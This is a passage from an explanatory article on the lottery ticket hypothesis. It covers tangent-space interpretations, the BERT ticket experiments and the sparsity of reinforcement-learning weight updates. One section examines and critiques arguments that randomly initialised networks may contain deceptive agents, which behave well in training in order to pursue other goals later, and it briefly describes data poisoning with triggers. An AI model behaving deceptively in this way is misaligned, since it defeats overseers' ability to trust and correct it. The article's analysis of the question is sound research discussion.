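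The candidates in a Bayesian mixture also make fixed predictions, whereas subnetworks change as their weights do. The winning neurons in Edelman and colleagues' parity experiment had a high test error before training and then learned quickly. Their initial predictions would have given little reason to prefer them.

Reweighting and gradient descent can even favour different candidates. In the earlier three-neuron example, the right answer was 2x₁ + x₂. Neuron A could supply 2x₁ and neuron C could supply x₂. A Bayesian mixture that treated these as two complete predictions would end up with nearly all its weight on 2x₁, which is much the better prediction, and would keep missing x₂. Gradient descent strengthened C because A had left x₂ unexplained.

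Another difference is that training repeats its data. In Frankle and Carbin's main experiment, the MNIST network processed 3 million images, or each training image about 50 times. A Bayesian calculation would count each image once.

Routes with entirely separate weights match the Bayesian picture most closely. With κ = 2, a small route grows exponentially at a rate set by its usefulness, much as a Bayesian candidate's weight grows at a rate set by its advantage. But a route's growth slows when other routes remove the error, while a better candidate keeps gaining weight relative to a worse one as long as new examples arrive. Ordinary networks, where many routes share weights, match the Bayesian picture even less closely.

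### The tangent-space version

Wentworth concluded that the list of candidates has to be something other than subnetworks. The alternative starts from lazy training, where the weights barely move. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δθ for the change in them, the network's output is then approximately

f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · df/dθ(x, θ₀).

The derivative df/dθ measures how much the output for input x changes with each weight. Every choice of weight change Δθ gives a different function, and Wentworth calls the set of these functions the parameter tangent space. In this version, these functions are the lottery tickets. The random starting weights determine the set, and training picks a function from it that fits the data.

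For example, suppose a two-weight route computes abx, starting with a = 1 and b = 2, and the correct output is 3x. To a first approximation, changing the weights by Δa and Δb adds (2Δa + Δb)x to the initial output of 2x, so any changes with 2Δa + Δb = 1 are winning tickets. Gradient descent on this approximation ends at the smallest such change, Δa = 0.4 and Δb = 0.2. With these changes, the route's actual output is 1.4 × 2.2 × x = 3.08x, which is nearly correct, and both weights are still in use, so no subnetwork has won.

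In the tangent-space version, gradient descent can reach the candidates without pruning. This version can be tested by finding the best function in the tangent space and comparing it with the trained network. Participants in the forum debate said researchers had done this for infinitely wide networks, and that the results were somewhat worse than ordinary training on problems that weren't very hard. They also agreed that this version can't explain how neurons learn new features, because what each neuron computes doesn't change. Later commenters doubted that the approximation holds for recent language models, and one pointed to results where it did substantially worse even on ordinary fully connected networks.

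The error barriers between copies of a network are further evidence against the linear approximation. Suppose two copies start from the same weights and both stay within the approximation. At any point on the straight line between their weights, the score for each class is then a weighted average of the two copies' scores, so any input that both copies classify correctly is classified correctly there too. The error on the line therefore can't exceed the sum of the two copies' errors, which is about 17% for two ResNet-20s with 8.3% error each.

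A large barrier between two accurate copies shows that training left the tangent space. Frankle and colleagues found barriers in every full network they tested that was larger than LeNet when the copies trained separately from step zero.

The barriers disappear if the copies separate a little later. A weaker version could therefore still be true, in which the tickets are the functions near the weights at, say, step 2,000. The approximation would predict low error along the line, but the low error could have other explanations. Even in this weaker version, the training steps before that point help to produce the candidates.

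### Did the winner survive its own training?

In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo started from the informal version of the conjecture and asked whether larger networks might keep improving because they hold more lottery tickets. Daniel Filan, another researcher, objected that the original experiments, which trained subnetworks in isolation, don't support that version. Kokotajlo agreed and added a note to the question saying that the description had gone beyond the evidence.

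Kokotajlo had earlier argued for continuity. The ticket at the start and the subnetwork at the end consist of the same connections, because one finds the first by resetting the second's weights to their initial values. If they weren't the same thing in some deeper sense, training would have to destroy one good subnetwork and build another from exactly the same connections. Filan replied that we should expect this, because each weight changes in response to all the others over a long training run, so the connections can end up doing something quite different from what they did at first. Besides, the ticket at the start is only easy to train and doesn't perform well.

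The distances that Frankle and colleagues measured suggest that in small networks the winner is partly there from the start and partly built by training. When the MNIST ticket was trained alone, its weights ended up closer to the values they reached in the full network than a random subnetwork's weights did to theirs, though still some distance away. The ResNet-20 ticket was no closer than a random subnetwork.

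Filan also said that convincing evidence would be a ticket, found by pruning a trained network and resetting its weights, that already performs well before retraining. The supermask with 86% accuracy on MNIST comes close to meeting this test, but the one with 41% on CIFAR-10 doesn't. The MNIST result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the mask deliberately leaves out every weight that changed sign during training, and that alone makes the remaining starting weights resemble the trained ones.

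A better test would compare two masks for the same starting weights, one from training the network and pruning it, the other from searching the frozen starting weights, as in Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method. If both masks kept nearly the same connections, that would be strong evidence that training had found a subnetwork that was already good. Tsayag and Lindenbaum don't make this comparison. The overlap would have to be measured against chance, since two unrelated masks that each keep half of the weights share about half of the connections they keep.

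### Selection, construction and deception

The subnetwork and tangent-space versions both describe training as selection. The starting weights supply a set of candidates, and training strengthens one of them instead of constructing a solution step by step. Wentworth regards this as the central idea of all such hypotheses. The purest example is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction whose candidates are all possible computer programs. It uses the Bayesian calculation above and gives longer programs lower prior weights. Biological evolution differs because complex animals were not among the options when it began.

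If training is selection, the benefit of a larger network depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. In an answer to Kokotajlo's question, the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that scaling up brings little if very good candidates are hardly better than ordinary ones. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 1,000 independent candidates to a million raises the expected best from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If the distribution has a long tail of exceptional candidates, the best could easily become 30 times as good. Neither figure applies directly to subnetworks, because they share weights and so aren't independent draws.

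Selection also has a more worrying implication. Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, suggests that on some versions of the hypothesis, randomly initialised networks already contain deceptive agents. A deceptive agent here is one that behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Demski labels the claim contentious. *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* restates it, and a comment there spells out the argument for the tangent-space version:

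1. Training discards every ticket that fits the data less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random.
2. Deceptive tickets are among the candidates from the beginning.
3. A deceptive ticket that fits the data is as likely to win as any other that does.
4. More of the tickets that fit the data are deceptive than aligned, so we should expect deception.

If this is right, a training method that avoids introducing deception would not be enough, because the deception would be in the network before training starts.

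The second step is true only in a very weak sense. *Parsing Abram* includes the reply that a rock also "contains" many deceptive agents, if one treats it as a giant mixture of computations. The subset-sum proofs support this reply. If some network of moderate size is deceptive, a large enough random network contains an approximation of it, along with approximations of every honest network of the same size, and someone would still have to choose the mask that isolates the deceptive one.

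*Parsing Abram* cites data poisoning as evidence that deceptive subnetworks may be present at the start. In data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the network misbehaves when it encounters a certain trigger. But the network is trained on those examples, so training could equally well have built the bad behaviour.

The first step misdescribes the tangent-space version. Within the linear approximation, and with squared error, gradient descent always reaches the solution closest to the starting weights, as it did with Δa = 0.4 and Δb = 0.2. The randomness comes from the starting weights. The number of deceptive tickets that fit the data therefore doesn't determine the odds that one of them wins. Those odds depend on how often a deceptive solution is the closest one. The comment doesn't estimate this, and it doesn't defend the fourth step.

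Others in the debate suggested that harmless tickets might outnumber deceptive ones, or that a ticket might become deceptive only through training. The Bayesian example with 1,000 slightly worse rivals shows how the first possibility could work. The second fits the subnetwork version better than the tangent-space version. It would remove the concern about random networks, but training could still produce deception.

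One part of Demski's argument still holds despite these objections. Some proposals for avoiding deception assume that the network isn't deceptive yet and are meant to keep it that way, so they need a reason to believe it isn't deceptive at the start. The results on small features suggest a reason. Random weights often contain the beginnings of a four-input detector but almost never those of a 20-input one, and a deceptive agent would presumably be far more complex than either. Bebchuk and Shavit could follow each code from the first step of training because they knew what to look for, whereas the early signs of deception inside a network are unknown.

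## Do large language models show the same pattern?

Language models usually learn in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning adapts them to a particular task. The experiments below study fine-tuning, so they start from weights that are already trained. They can show whether a fine-tuned model comes to rely on a small part of its weights, but not whether a random start contained a winning subnetwork.

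### Winning tickets in BERT

BERT is an early language model trained to fill in missing words. Its standard version has 110 million weights and 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP, a block of ordinary neurons.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) used the pretrained weights as the initialization and ran iterative magnitude pruning on each task. Each round deleted 10% of the remaining weights, so removing 70% takes 12 rounds. They counted a subnetwork as a winning ticket if it scored within one standard deviation of the full model.

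They found such tickets on all eleven tasks they tried, with between 40% and 90% of the weights deleted. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Weights deleted | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
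| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Filling in missing words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

Scores are the percentage of correct answers, except for CoLA, which uses a correlation multiplied by 100, and SQuAD, which uses overlap with the right answer. One other task also allowed 90% sparsity, but that ticket means little because full BERT scored only 54.9% on the task and a random mask scored 53.5%.

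Both the mask and the pretrained weights mattered. Rewinding to a later point in fine-tuning did not notably improve the results, although it had in the large image classifiers. Pretraining seems to replace the early training steps that those classifiers needed. The BERT tickets are therefore closer to rewound subnetworks than to winning tickets in the original sense.

Chen and colleagues also tested masks that delete 70% of the weights on tasks other than the ones they came from. The mask from the missing-word task worked as well on every other task as the mask found on that task. Most of the other masks didn't transfer fully, although seven of the eleven came within 2.5 points on at least half of the other tasks. Deleting the smallest pretrained weights, without the repeated training, matched the tasks' own masks in only four cases. If pretraining had already concentrated BERT's abilities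 in its largest weights, we might expect this simpler method to work better, though removing 70% of the weights at once also damages a network more than removing them in small steps.

BERT, with 110 million weights, is the largest model discussed here that researchers took through the full cycle of training, pruning and rewinding. Larger tests may exist, and BERT's size doesn't indicate whether bigger models contain tickets. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes related work on other transformers. In models that handle both images and text, subnetworks that fully matched the original model's accuracy were difficult to find, but subnetworks with 50–70% of the weights removed kept 99% of it.

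### Many subnetworks can learn the same task

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT in two ways. They removed either small individual weights or whole attention heads and MLPs, choosing the heads and MLPs whose removal seemed likely to affect the loss least. They stopped when the fine-tuned model was about to fall below 90% of its full score, and compared three subnetworks of the same size:

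- the "good" one, which survived pruning;
- a random one;
- a "bad" one, made of everything that pruning had removed plus enough of the survivors to reach the same size.

They then reset each subnetwork to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned it alone. The table gives average scores over five runs, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Full BERT | Heads and MLPs: good / random / bad | Individual weights: good / random / bad |
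|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 80 / 79 / 80 | 84 / 76 / 62 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 92 | 89 / 84 / 77 | 91 / 81 / 61 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93 | 87 / 89 / 86 | 92 / 83 / 82 |
| CoLA | 56 | 50 / 42 / 41 | 54 / 16 / 2 |

When pruning removed whole heads and MLPs, the choice of subnetwork made little difference on some tasks. On MNLI, even the bad subnetwork learned as well as the good one. When pruning removed individual weights, the good subnetworks did clearly better, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results.

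The bad subnetworks overlapped with the good ones. If the good subnetwork keeps 60% of the model, the bad one consists of the other 40% plus a third of the good one. So the result shows that BERT has many trainable subnetworks, but not that it has many separate ones.

The good subnetworks also changed from run to run. Prasanna and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random starts for the small output layer added for each task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs on which heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the procedure could remove many of them with about equal success.

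These results are evidence against a single privileged set of heads, but they mostly concern what a subnetwork can learn alone. Prasanna and colleagues also tested the subnetworks inside the fine-tuned model, without retraining. On MNLI, the good set of individual weights scored 78% and the bad set 32%, slightly below the 35% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The bad set's low score is weak evidence that the good set dominates, because a random set of the same size scored 33%. Deleting about half of BERT's weights without regard to their magnitude is enough to ruin its accuracy.

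### A direct test of competing subnetworks

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, asked whether BERT learns to generalise by switching from one subnetwork to another, as the small parity network did. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where a model can often guess whether one sentence implies another by checking whether they share words. They then tested it on HANS, a set of examples on which such shortcuts fail. "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", although they contain the same words.

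The timing resembled grokking. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off early, while accuracy on the harder HANS examples began to rise much later. HANS accuracy ended at 86.7% on examples that swap subject and object, but at only about 33% on two types of example with subordinate clauses.

To find subnetworks, Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned weights and trained a mask over the heads and MLPs so that the masked model would reproduce the full model's predictions. They replaced each removed part's output with its average instead of zero. Because the weights stayed frozen, this is a direct test of what the fine-tuned model contains. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds at each of two sparsity levels.

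With half of the heads and MLPs removed, all 12 subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores differed widely. One scored 50.2% on sentences with an "if" clause and 19.5% on swapped subjects and objects, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4% on the same two types. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got 74–76% of MNLI examples right, compared with 83.3% for the full model, but almost all failed on nearly every type of HANS example.

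A subnetwork can therefore look near-optimal on ordinary examples while lacking much of what the full model has learned. On both this task and a second one about paraphrases, no subnetwork with more than 30% of the parts removed generalised as well as the full model.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of the competition account. If a model generalises because one subnetwork displaces the others, it should contain subnetworks that have no parts in common and solve the task in different ways. Instead, the same nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including those that didn't generalise. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, we would expect them to share 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008, heads. The subnetworks also shared every MLP, because the search never removed one, although it could have.

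This overlap doesn't rule out every rival, because searches from 12 seeds can't cover all the masks. But if the model had contained a complete spare solution made from different heads, some of the searches could have settled on it.

The other prediction is that the model's effective size shrinks when it starts to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues defined effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy stays within 3 points of the full model's, and measured it at successive stages of fine-tuning. On MNLI it stayed roughly constant, but on HANS it rose steeply as the model began to generalise. In the parity network, the active subnetwork shrank to six or eight neurons when generalisation began.

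Their measure compares accuracies rather than individual predictions, so early in fine-tuning a small subnetwork can match the full model on HANS by failing the same hard examples. This makes the early effective size small. The effective size later rose, which still contradicts the prediction that the generalising model would need fewer parts.

### A shared core with additions

The nine shared heads were already present in the subnetworks found just before HANS accuracy began to rise. Four of them connect words that occur in both sentences, and some of the others connect neighbouring words. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core, and propose that BERT first learns to use these simple features and then adds heads that build on them.

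A simplified example shows how this differs from a takeover. Suppose one component outputs 1 when the second sentence uses only words from the first. A later component subtracts 1 if the first component is active and the subject and object have swapped places. The first component alone gets the ordinary examples right and the swapped ones wrong, and adding the second corrects the swapped ones. Deleting the first component also disables the second, which subtracts only when the first is active.

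Removing heads from BERT gave a similar result. Without one core head, accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing a head outside the core lowered accuracy on the swapped examples by 0.5 points on average. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed three core heads together, that accuracy fell to 3.6%, a bigger drop than the three separate drops combined. So the heads that compute the shortcut are also necessary for overcoming it.

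In terms of the growth law, the added heads are more like the neuron that learned the missing x₂ part than like a group that replaces another. The shortcut leaves some errors that other components can still learn to correct. In Varma and colleagues' one-layer transformers, either circuit could fit all the training data, so one could replace the other. This may explain why competition describes modular addition better than it describes BERT, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

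Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar core of eight heads for the paraphrase task, five of which also belonged to the MNLI core. The five shared heads may have already detected repeated words before fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test this. The main results also held for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and for GPT-2, although GPT-2 also showed some behaviour that they couldn't explain. They caution that models with seven billion weights or more may generalise differently.

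### Reinforcement learning changes few stored weights

Newer language models often undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. In the usual version, the model produces answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this stage. Across seven algorithms and ten models, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

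The changed weights were spread through nearly all the layers. To test whether training these weights alone was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues returned to the model from before reinforcement learning and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. This model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, and the fully trained one scored 69.8%. In a second comparison, with a different algorithm, the scores were 41.9% and 40.3%, respectively.

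The restricted training also led to almost the same final weights. In the two experiments, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. The looser comparison is weak evidence because, at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in this kind of training, a weight would have to move in the same direction for about 100 steps to change by 0.0001.

The same weights also tended to change in different runs. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. The overlap stayed well above chance when the data and the algorithm differed too.

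Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to those the model would already give. Supervised training on such answers left up to 91.2% of weights unchanged, whereas one reinforcement-learning method left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar. Two common techniques for limiting how much the model changes had little effect on the sparsity.

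### How rounding hides small changes

These models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers in this format are roughly 1/128 of the weight's size apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight (*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, 2026).

Near 0.02, for example, the gap between neighboring stored values is about 0.00012. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction. Near 0.0001, the gap is only about 0.0000005, so a single step is enough. A change that alters the stored value of a small weight can therefore be too small to alter that of a large one.

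Many systems avoid losing these changes by keeping a second, more precise copy of the weights during training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that small changes add up in this copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. Even so, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* found that only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Training can therefore change nearly every weight in the precise copy while almost none of the rounded weights change from one step to the next.

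Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise the way changes were counted by Mukherjee and colleagues, who treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, whatever the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.0001, this would miss a change of 5%. Using a test that adjusts for the weight's size, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the sparsity was often lower than the earlier estimates.

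When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for small changes to show, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025), which reports that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, although performance doesn't improve.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the software they studied kept more precise copies of the weights, in which small changes could accumulate. They argue that the pretrained model also influences which weights change. They compared one layer across five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. The result averaged about 0.58 in most parts of the layer, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47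 expected by chance.

Part of this overlap could still come from rounding. All five models started from the same weights, so in each model the same small weights would have been the easiest to change visibly. Even unrelated updates could then change overlapping sets of weights.

### Why the changed weights need not dominate

In these reinforcement-learning experiments, the weights outside the mask keep their pretrained values and still contribute to every answer, whereas in a lottery ticket they are set to zero. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a sparse change doesn't make the resulting model sparse.

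The network with five direct routes shows the difference. Its weights of 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.12 add up to 0.15, so it outputs 0.15x when the right answer is 0.5x. Changing only the second weight, from −0.41 to −0.06, brings the total to 0.5 and makes the network correct. That one change accounts for the whole improvement, but the second weight on its own would output −0.06x, which is far from 0.5x. Raising any of the other four weights by 0.35 would have worked equally well.

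To test for dominance, researchers would need to set a language model's unchanged weights to zero. Freezing those weights tests only whether the changed weights are enough to adapt a model that already works.

Even adaptation may not depend on a special set of weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1% of a model's weights. They tried 20 random subsets on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using mathematics problems and a sorting task. Training nearly any of these subsets worked at least as well as training every weight, although any two subsets shared almost no weights. Performance fell sharply only when about 0.01% of the weights or fewer were trainable.

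Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each training step needs to move the model in only a few directions, and that almost any large random sample of weights can do this. In the smaller model, they estimated that 44 directions accounted for nearly all the relevant variation. Their proof assumes that these directions are spread across many weights. At the 1% level, the masks needed a learning rate 100 times as high as full training did, and training collapsed more often.

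Their result doesn't hold for every selection of weights. Training only the first or last layer did worse than training a random set of the same size. Zhu and colleagues found that training only the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main patterns worked badly, while training small weights outside those patterns closely followed the course of full training. Magnitude pruning would delete many of these small weights first, so the subnetwork that reinforcement learning adjusts can be very different from the one a lottery-ticket experiment would keep.
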